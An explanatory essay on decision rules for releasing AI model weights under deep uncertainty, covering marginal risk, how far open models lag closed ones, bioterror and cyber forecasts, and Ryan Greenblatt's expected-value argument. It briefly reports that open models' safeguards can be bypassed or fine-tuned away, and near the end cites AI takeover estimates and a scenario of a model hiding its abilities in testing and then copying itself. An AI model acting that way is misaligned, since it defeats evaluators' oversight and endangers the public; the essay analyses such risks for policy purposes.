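# Decision rules for releasing AI model weights under deep uncertainty

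## Why is releasing model weights a choice under deep uncertainty?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them, but it cannot get them back once they are published. It also has to decide without an agreed probability that someone will seriously misuse the model. Governments face the same choice indirectly when they write rules on publication.

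A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options based on their payoffs in different possible states of the world. Four approaches are prominent candidates here. Maximizing expected value means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst payoff is best. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best available one in a given state. Robust decision-making is a method for testing options across many possible futures to find one that does tolerably well in most of them. The four can lead to different choices given the same facts, and how much that matters depends on the kind of uncertainty the chooser faces.

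### Open weights and hosted access

Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and modify them. With hosted access, users send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and get outputs back, but never hold the weights. A developer that offers only hosted access can watch for misuse, ban users, repair failed safeguards, or switch the model off.

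Open weights differ from open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that open source traditionally means access to code, data and methods, so that others can rebuild the system, and that most "open" AI models come without their training data. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to run and change a model.

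Any decision about releasing weights should take the benefits of openness into account. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several. Users can run an open model without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a special task, and pay only for computing power. Nobody can alter or retire the model they are using. Some safety research also needs the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that open weights spread the power to decide what a model may do, and make many products less dependent on a few suppliers.

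Open models can cost much less to run than closed ones, for attackers as well as other users. In the institute's tests, one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two closed models from the US company Anthropic. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model.

### Why a developer cannot take a release back

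The simplest reason is that a developer cannot recall every copy of its weights. It can ask the sites that distribute them to stop, but as Kapoor and colleagues explain, people who already have copies can keep them and share them through peer-to-peer networks. Legal terms give the developer only weak control over how people use the weights. Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, the models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

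Releasing the weights also removes the safeguards that depend on controlling access to a hosted model, such as monitoring, input and output filters, and the power to ban users. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the weights, but AISI notes that anyone who holds them can often reverse it easily. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

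Attackers often don't need to go that far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells hosted access, and they report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Better refusal training would help only against tricks of this kind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to such tricks than other Chinese open models, but added that users who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are.

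Hosted models' safeguards can fail too, as defenders of openness point out. Users trick the models into giving forbidden answers, and some developers let customers fine-tune them. On any given day, the gap in protection between hosted and open models may therefore be smaller than it looks, but hosted models have an advantage over time because they can be fixed after release. When someone finds a hole in a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can close it for every user at once. The publisher of open weights can only release a better version, and people with bad intentions can keep using the old one.

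A developer that publishes its weights may not learn that there is a problem, because by default it does not see what people do with the weights they download. The companies that rent out computing power for open models know which models their customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues think some monitoring through them is possible, but this would not cover models run on private machines. Publication therefore removes the means of correcting a mistake and much of the evidence that there was one. Withholding is reversible, since the developer can still publish the weights later.

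### Marginal risk and how far open models lag

How harmful a release is depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. If ten downloadable models can already write a convincing fraudulent email, an eleventh adds almost no risk, even if people use it to write many such emails. Kapoor and colleagues built their assessment of misuse around this comparison, and the NTIA, a US government agency, adopted a similar one in its 2024 report on open weights. When Kapoor and colleagues surveyed past studies of seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, they found that most had not clearly measured marginal risk. The concept still applies to the models of 2026, but their lower estimates of danger do not, because they were writing about models such as Llama 2, which are now far out of date. Assessing each release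 only against the one before can also miss cumulative risk, since a series of releases can each add little and together add a great deal.

Estimating marginal risk requires knowing what people can already download, which changes every few months. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI found that leading open models perform on cyber tasks about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and its simulated networks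 had no defenders.

Later measurements are similar but don't agree exactly. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes running results on its *Open-weight models* page, put the lag in general ability at about four months in May 2026 and the cyber lag at six to seven months in October. CAISI found the opposite order for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model four months older on cyber tasks and one six months older overall. The newest general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). He found that, as of 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days. Raschka compares only public models, and the laboratories may have reached those scores earlier in private.

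A lag in months is an awkward measure of marginal risk, though, because models can improve a great deal in a month. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish without help. It gave access only to selected defenders. By September, Fasano and colleagues had reported that the open model GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Their report comes from a rival of GLM-5.3's developer, but evidence from Epoch AI points the same way. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

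Closed models had meanwhile become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Publishing the weights of models like these two would add much more to what attackers can download than publishing another model at the level of GLM-5.2, even if both were within the same few months of the frontier.

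### Known risk, ignorance and deep uncertainty

If a developer could look back on a thousand releases of similar models and count how many had led to serious harm, it would face a choice under known risk. Like an insurer pricing fire cover, it would not know the outcome, but everyone would accept the probabilities. Ignorance is the other extreme, where the developer can list the possibilities but has no grounds for thinking any one more likely than another.

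Developers deciding whether to release weights have test results, measured lags and some history, but this evidence does not fix a probability. Two well-informed people can review all of it and arrive at 2% and 30%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses "deep uncertainty" as another name for ambiguity, where the chooser can specify the possible states of the world but puts no probability distribution on them. Policy analysts often use the term more widely, for situations where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of the world or the value of outcomes. The wider sense suits open weights better because people who argue about them disagree on all three.

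Forecasts of the probability of misuse exist, but no long record of comparable cases supports them, and the NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after the models were released. More testing will not settle the marginal risk either, because that depends on comparing what happens after a release with what would have happened without it, and nobody ever observes both. Dominitz and Manski call this kind of obstacle an identification problem, a gap in knowledge that does not shrink as the sample grows, because the extra data are of the same kind as the old. Another thousand runs on a simulated network would show more precisely what a model can do there, but not how many criminals will use it or how many of those would otherwise have used something else.

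People also disagree about which model of the world is right. A system that finds security holes helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Whether open access does net harm depends on which group moves faster, and that depends on how quickly organisations install repairs, which can't be learned by testing the AI system.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, stresses that policy choice under uncertainty requires values as well as knowledge, and that no amount of knowledge can supply the values. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much privacy for hospitals, or independence for small companies, would justify a small added chance of a crippling attack on somebody else. Manski calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling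 certitudes", and a good part of the public argument over open weights looks like that. One side is sure that openness adds little danger and the other is sure that it adds a lot, though the evidence compels neither conclusion.

### Options, states and payoffs

Decision theory gives such arguments a common form. In the notation of Dominitz and Manski, *C* is the set of options, *S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *w*(*c*, *s*) is the payoff of option *c* in state *s*. The chooser wants the option with the highest payoff in the true state but does not know which state is true.

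Eliminating weakly dominated options is almost uncontroversial. Option *d* weakly dominates option *c* if *w*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *w*(*c*, *s*) in every state *s* and *w*(*d*, *s*) > *w*(*c*, *s*) in at least one. Choosing *c* over *d* then gives a worse result in at least one state and a better result in none.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much this helps a developer. The developer can release the weights at once, choose staged release, or withhold the weights and offer hosted access. Staged release means widening access in steps and publishing the weights only if no step gives a reason to stop. The two possible states are a mild world, where open weights would add little misuse, and a severe world, where they would enable serious misuse.

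| Option | Mild world | Severe world |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release | +100 | −400 |
| Staged release | +70 | −80 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Withholding scores zero in both columns because it is the baseline, which already includes the good and harm from hosted access. The other figures count only what open weights would add or take away. Any unit works if it is used throughout. Staged release scores 30 less than immediate release in the mild world because of delay and an occasional false alarm. In the severe world it still scores below zero because the steps can miss the danger. Its score of −80 would follow, for example, if the steps missed the danger one time in five, each miss lost the full 400, and stopping in time lost nothing.

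The states are facts about the world that the developer's choice does not alter. Columns labelled "a serious attack happens" and "no serious attack happens" would not meet this condition, because releasing the weights might cause the attack. With those columns, release would seem to dominate withholding, since it adds the benefits of openness in either column, but the comparison would ignore the effect of release on the chance of an attack. "Open weights would enable serious misuse" is true or false whatever the developer does. Withholding the weights in the severe world avoids enabling that misuse, but does not change the fact that release would enable it.

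Each payoff is also an average over the outcomes possible in that world. In the severe world, for example, the −400 might combine a 90% chance of +100 with a 10% chance of −4,900. A release could therefore turn out well by luck even in the severe world, and the worst conceivable outcome is much worse than the worst number in the table. This averaging is a simplification, because it treats chance within each world as known risk and limits deep uncertainty to which world is real.

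None of the three options is dominated, because none is at least as good as another in both columns. Release is best in the mild world and worst in the severe one, withholding is the reverse, and staged release comes second in both. The developer could, however, rule out a fourth option, publication under a licence that forbids misuse, if the licence deterred a few honest users and criminals ignored it. With payoffs of +95 and −400, it would be dominated by immediate release. But options that are seriously discussed usually have some advantage in at least one state that someone considers possible, and an option that is strictly best in at least one state cannot be dominated. This is why the statistician Thomas Ferguson, quoted by Dominitz and Manski, called cases with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting".

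The result depends on which states the developer includes. Release dominates every other option if the developer rules out the severe world, and withholding does if the developer rules out the mild one. Someone who is certain that either world can be ruled out has no decision problem left, which may be why people on each side of the argument so often find the other side's hesitation baffling. Dominitz and Manski warn against using too small a set of states because it makes defensible options look dominated. The theory does not protect against states that nobody thought to include.

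The table does not give *q*, the probability that the severe world is the real one. If the developer and its critics agreed on *q*, the table would describe a choice under known risk.

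## How well are the chances of misuse known?

Nobody has measured *q*, and no published number can simply be used in its place. The available evidence is a small set of forecasts and models, mostly about biological attacks, where the worst outcomes are most severe and the fewest past cases are recorded.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The largest survey of experts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that probability would change in thirteen scenarios where language models gained a new capability. The median expert's initial estimate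 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% for the scenario where models could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

Survey participants also considered a scenario more directly relevant to open weights, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% in that scenario, and at 0.4% if two sets of measures were in place. The first required frontier developers to keep their weights closed and protect their models against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions. Under the second, major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Pairing closed weights with jailbreak protection makes sense because open weights would undo that protection, but it leaves no way to tell how much of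 the reduction comes from closed weights. The reduction also includes the effect of DNA screening, which would hinder even an attacker who used an open model.

Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast should then have been 1.5%.

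A later survey from the same institute suggests that people did not reason that way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reported forecasts from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They forecast a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, even though the o3 result was public by then. The comparison is loose because the two surveys asked different people, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasters who say "if models can do this, the risk is that" will give the same risk once models can do it.

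The answers also varied widely around the median. The middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The lower figure would mean about one such outbreak every 20,000 years, and the higher figure about one every century.

Parry and colleagues ran their survey alongside a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting basic molecular biology. One group had only the internet, while the other also had language models from summer 2025, several of them with biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters thus overestimated how much models would help beginners in the lab, though they had underestimated how soon models would pass a virology test.

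### A model of lone attackers

A forecaster can also build the probability up from parts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by one to five people without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation. The model starts with the number of people who have suitable training and resources. It multiplies this by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get that far without being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies by the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths, and by the number of people such an epidemic would kill.

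Righetti then supposes that AI without safeguards passes two thresholds by enabling a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to do the laboratory work and helping them produce a satisfactory plan. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own figures. The brackets give 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Before the thresholds | After them |
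|---|---:|---:|
| People able to make a virus (Righetti) | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (reviewers' median) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year (Righetti) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year (reviewers' median) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

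The often-cited estimate of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year is the difference between Righetti's two death figures. It is an average. In almost every year nobody would die, and much of the average comes from a small chance of very large epidemics.

In the model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable have less training and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try. Righetti also doubles the share of less-trained people who would make an attempt, guessing that better odds of success would tempt more of them. Without that doubling, a rough multiplication of the central values gives a fourfold rise instead of a sevenfold one.

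Righetti settled on 0.15% before learning of the 0.3% in the institute's survey, so the two central figures support each other to some extent. However, they measure different things, because the survey set a higher threshold for deaths but counted accidents and all types of attackers. The agreement of the eleven reviewers is weaker support, because they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap, so each was confident the other was wrong. The reviewers were also less certain about parameters further removed from laboratory work. Their median range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

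### Cyber misuse

Forecasters of cyber misuse have much more evidence to work with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts the decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases available to cyber experts with biology, where effectively no sophisticated attacks have been attempted in modern times. Even so, there is no widely accepted yearly probability of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack to compare with the 0.3%. Past incidents show what attackers did with older tools, but forecasters don't know how much a new model would change that.

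Risk modellers try to fill the gap with structured judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a scenario into parameters and asks experts to estimate each one at each level of AI capability and say how sure they are. Because experts are scarce, it also uses language models to simulate them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from a workshop on such methods, notes that simulated experts have given coherent and plausible estimates for cyber risks. Checking those estimates against real outcomes is still an unsolved problem. The workshop paper adds that groups of human experts diverge, so even their answers are an uncertain standard.

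### Whether such numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on numbers like these. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about human extinction, but much of the argument also applies to misuse. A probability can be based on a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases that someone can count, or on a reliable model, such as the laws of motion astronomers use to work out an asteroid's path. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither exists for an AI catastrophe, so estimates rest on subjective judgment, and putting a number on that judgment makes it look more solid than it is. They call this "pseudo-quantification" in the essay's subtitle.

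The usual way to test subjective forecasts is to compare them with outcomes, but that hardly works for rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 0.03%. The first forecast implies about a 91% chance of thirty years without an epidemic and the second about 99%, so thirty such years would barely favour the second over the first.

Righetti's estimate of how many people would try an attack depends heavily on the reference class. Past cases of people who sought biological, chemical or nuclear weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with scientific training, while a comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents suggests about 0.1. Both rates are defensible, and the final risk estimate is roughly proportional to the rate the modeller picks. This problem is less serious for cyber misuse because there are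 many past attacks to count, though few of them involved models like today's.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that the risks are negligible. In a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give no probabilities for their own predictions about AI, and they recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

Defenders of forecasting can accept most of this, and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute does. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he discusses an earlier tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. He says nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, but thinks it important to record and compare what people believe. Righetti adds that experts are often the main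 source of information about terrorism because the data are so sparse, and that splitting a forecast into parameters shows where people disagree. A developer that refuses to use a numerical forecast must still release or withhold the weights, and either choice implies some view of the danger.

The laboratory trial gives a little evidence on whether the forecasters have any skill. Superforecasters, who predicted success rates of 8% without language models and 16% with them, came much closer to the actual results than virologists, who predicted 30% and 40%. The groups were small and the differences between them noisy. Even the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately disagreed about the chance of a major outbreak, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%.

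The sceptics are right that none of these figures should be treated as known risk, but the figures do carry some information. Three quarters of the respondents in the 2026 survey put the yearly risk at 1% or less, so anyone who wanted to use 20% would need to justify it. Expert judgment seems able to rule out some extreme values, but not to estimate the risk to within a factor of ten.

### What more testing could settle

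Tests can show what a model can do and whether it helps untrained people. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result of the laboratory trial, 65 of the original 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, but some of that may be conformity, because the respondents had seen each other's answers as well as the result.

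The forecasters also said how they would revise their risk estimates if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in success rates, about as clear a result as a trial could give, would therefore roughly double the median, while the forecasters' initial estimates differed by a factor of 200. Results also go out of date, so a trial of models from the summer of 2025 provides little evidence about those that a developer might publish now.

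*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that research on AI and biological risk was young and often speculative, and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. Those models are now far out of date. The paper's advice to study every step from intention to harm is still useful, because even a good test of one step leaves the others uncertain.

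The number and intentions of attackers are the hardest part of that chain to study. Righetti expects further research to reduce this uncertainty less than uncertainty about the other parts, partly because public records omit many plots that police foiled or plotters abandoned. Records of incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States imply about one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true number was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many. Governments can estimate the threat somewhat better than developers can because they have access to secret information.

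Better records would still leave the chances of misuse uncertain, because intentions change. Terrorists' choice of weapon shifts with world events, and publicity can inspire imitators. If people are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at, publishing a capable model could itself raise the number who try. No test before release can measure this effect. Righetti concludes that some of the uncertainty may be irreducible and that people will have to make decisions about advanced AI despite it.

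### From a yearly risk to *q*

The yearly figures, including 0.3%, are probabilities of an event in one year, so they can't be used as *q* in the worked example. There, *q* is the probability that the severe world is the real one, and that world could go for years without an attack.

The yearly figures also include harm that a release would not cause. The 0.3% includes laboratory accidents and attackers who use no AI. Righetti's increase from 0.15% to 1.0% is closer to the risk from a release, but it is the effect of AI passing certain thresholds anywhere, before anyone adds safeguards. The marginal risk of publishing one model is only part of that increase, possibly a very small part.

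Suppose that the parties somehow agreed on this marginal figure. Let *r* be the probability that the release causes a catastrophe over the whole period that matters, *a* the chance of this in the severe world and *b* the chance in the mild world. Then

*r* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, so *q* = (*r* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

The payoff of −400 for release in the severe world could come from a 10% chance of −4,900 and a 90% chance of +100. If the release adds 0.1 percentage points of risk a year for five years, *r* is about 0.5%, and with *a* = 10% and *b* = 0, *q* is 5%. But the same −400 could come from a 1% chance of −49,900, a catastrophe about ten times as bad, and a 99% chance of +100. The payoff table would be the same, but *a* would be 1%, so the same *r* would give a *q* of 50%. Someone who had used 0.3% for *q* would have been too low by a factor of about 17 in the first case and 170 in the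 second.

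## What does maximizing expected value recommend?

This rule compares options by their probability-weighted average payoffs. For option *c*, the average is the sum of *p*(*s*)*w*(*c*, *s*) over all states *s*, where *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*. The worked example has only two states, so the sums are short:

- Release: 100(1 − *q*) − 400*q* = 100 − 500*q*
- Staged release: 70(1 − *q*) − 80*q* = 70 − 150*q*
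- Withhold: 0

Immediate release has the highest expected value when *q* is below 30/350, or about 8.6%. Staged release is best between that and 70/150, or about 46.7%, and withholding is best above that. At each of these break-even probabilities, two options have the same expected value.

| *q* | Release | Staged release | Withhold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 95 | 68.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 75 | 62.5 | 0 |
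| 20% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | −150 | −5 | 0 |

The values of 5% and 50% are the same ones found earlier for a 0.5% chance of a smaller and a larger catastrophe, respectively. The size of the harm alone can therefore change the recommendation from immediate release to withholding.

The break-even points also depend on the payoffs. Suppose that immediate release would lose 4,000 in the severe world instead of 400, and that staged release would lose 800 because its steps miss the danger one time in five. Immediate release would then be best only if *q* were below about 0.9%, and withholding would be best if *q* were above about 8%. A developer who put *q* at 10% would choose staged release under the original payoffs but would withhold the weights under these.

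### Why choose by the average?

One argument for the rule is that it works well in the long run. If someone takes the same gamble many times and the results are independent, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. This is why an insurer can ignore the luck of any one policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* lists several objections, two of which apply strongly to open weights. People make many important choices only once or a few times, and the results of repeated choices often depend on each other. A developer publishes only a handful of leading models. If the severe world is real for one model, it is probably real for the next, so the losses would arrive together instead of averaging out.

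In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage offered a justification that also covers a single choice. He began with people's preferences between options, without assuming that they have probabilities in their heads, and set out axioms that rational preferences should satisfy. Preferences should be complete, so that for any two options the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. They should also be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.

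Critics attack the sure-thing principle more than any other axiom. Under this principle, if two options give the same result when some event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does. Suppose a developer has two release plans and will shelve both if a rival publishes an equivalent model first. The consequences of shelving them should then not affect which plan the developer prefers.

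Savage defined probabilities through bets. Suppose a developer can choose between two bets with the same prize. One wins if the severe world is real, and the other wins if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 10 of the 100 balls are red. A developer who prefers the urn bet considers the severe world less than 10% likely. The share of red balls at which the developer has no preference between the bets is *q*. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all his axioms chooses as if maximizing expected value with a single set of probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) presents this result as the justification for subjective probability in statistics, including the prior, the probability a person holds before seeing the data.

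The theorem concerns average utility, a measure of how strongly the chooser prefers each outcome, not average dollars or deaths. In the worked example, a payoff of −400 means the developer would be indifferent between withholding the weights and releasing them when the severe world has a 20% chance of being real. A developer who dreads that world more should enter a larger loss and still maximize expected value.

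Savage's proof requires the decision-maker to have preferences over some very strange options, such as an act that brings bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity. The axioms require only consistency, so a developer with a *q* of 1% and another with a *q* of 60% can both satisfy all of them.

### Greenblatt's estimate for models that help make bioweapons

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) applied this kind of reasoning in unusual detail. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked whether it would be bad for models with that ability to become available as open weights.

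He guesses that open release would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if no such model were open and hosted models had good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of pandemics like COVID-19, which by his count killed around 30 million people. He puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". A chance of exactly 0.1% would give only 30,000 deaths a year, so his total implies either a chance closer to 0.3% or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19.

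At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, openness would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than the same model would with hosted access, and Greenblatt doubts that it would. If he had stopped there, he would have concluded under this rule that release does net harm. The result is sensitive to the death estimate, though. Righetti estimates 12,000 extra deaths a year from AI without safeguards in general, which would reduce the damage to between $12 billion and $120 billion a year. At the lower end, the ordinary benefits of openness might offset the damage.

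Greenblatt concludes that the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the deaths from weapons, because open weights could reduce a larger risk. He thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will escape human control and take over, and he expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. With open weights, researchers outside the AI companies could help reduce this risk by retraining the models freely and studying their internal workings. Open models would also show the public and governments what AI can do.

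Greenblatt's figures imply a very low break-even point, although he does not calculate it. Twenty percent of about 8.2 billion people is some 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths a year, release would have to lower that 20% by only about 0.001 percentage points for each year the deaths continued. An effect of that size is equally plausible in either direction. Release could lower the risk by enabling more safety research, but Greenblatt notes that open weights could also help outside researchers advance AI capabilities in general, which could raise it. Whether maximizing expected value favors release therefore depends on the direction of the net effect, which nobody has measured.

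Greenblatt says that if he expected companies and governments to handle future risks competently, there would be less takeover risk to reduce, and the deaths would probably not be worth it. Better access to hosted models for safety researchers would also make open weights much less valuable. He expects release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He thinks it would probably also become harmful once they can greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons. By December 2026, the best open models had overtaken the closed models he was writing about, so anyone using his argument now needs to check whether open models have crossed one of these thresholds.

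Other changes would reduce the expected harm from release. Greenblatt suggests that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though terrorists could train the model on virology again. He thinks that strict checks on orders for synthetic DNA could eliminate most of the risk from models at this level of ability.

### What his readers disputed

Some readers thought Greenblatt had overestimated the benefits. One wrote that safety researchers had barely used the large open models DeepSeek R1 and V3 and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by releasing small models, which would not become dangerous for some time. The reply was that better tools would make large open models more useful to researchers, but that further releases had a substantial chance of making almost no difference.

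Another reader doubted that many terrorists want to kill as many people as possible, since there are already cheap ways to do great damage and hardly anyone uses them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk considerably, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to support probabilities as low as his.

Others thought he had underestimated the harm. One thought 0.1% was too low. Another suggested that a wave of attacks could impair society's judgment at a critical time, and that a country such as North Korea, which probably could not build a leading model, might be able to adapt one. The hardest scenario for Greenblatt's argument is that a dangerous model hides its abilities during testing, the developer publishes it, and it then spreads copies of itself. Release would then increase the risk it was supposed to reduce.

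A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post compared the 100,000 deaths with the historical toll of epidemics. At the average epidemic death rate from 1900 to 2023, about 2.36 million people would die each year in today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would be an increase of about 4%. The comparison gives a sense of scale but does not affect the calculation, because 100,000 extra deaths count the same whatever the baseline.

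Although his estimate favours release, Greenblatt does not advocate it. He describes it as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against release at this level of ability. Expected value explains part of his position, since campaigning is a separate option and he thinks the effort would do more good on other causes. But he also says that a company publishing such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial and legitimate body such as a citizens' assembly had made the decision. This objection concerns who may impose deaths on strangers, which a total of expected deaths does not include.

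### When rare disasters dominate the average

It can be consistent to accept university virology classes and oppose releasing a model that teaches virology. People often argue that if the classes are acceptable, the release must be too, but the blog post *If a little is good is more better* objects that this assumes costs and benefits grow in proportion to the number of people who learn. Suppose that each user of a model produces a benefit of 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, which would destroy everyone's benefits and cost a further 500,000. With 1,000 users, the expected value is about +500. With 10 million users, a catastrophe is almost certain, and the expected value is about −500,000.

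Expected value is harder to use when catastrophes have no typical size, because the expected loss may be infinite. Suppose that a catastrophe ten times as large is twenty times less likely. Each tenfold increase in size then adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total stays finite. If a catastrophe ten times as large is only five times less likely, each increase adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Distributions where very large losses remain fairly likely have "heavy" or "fat" tails. A developer who enters −400 in the payoff table is assuming that the expected loss is finite.

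Past attacks are a poor guide to such an average. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, takes comfort that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. But if the distribution of deaths has a heavy tail, the average can be enormous even when the median is zero. Alexander has a better argument for expecting limited losses. AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects governments to react strongly to the first few deaths. He admits that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack happens in time to serve as a warning. If governments did react with a ban, it could prevent the release of more capable models, but it couldn't recall the weights that people had already downloaded.

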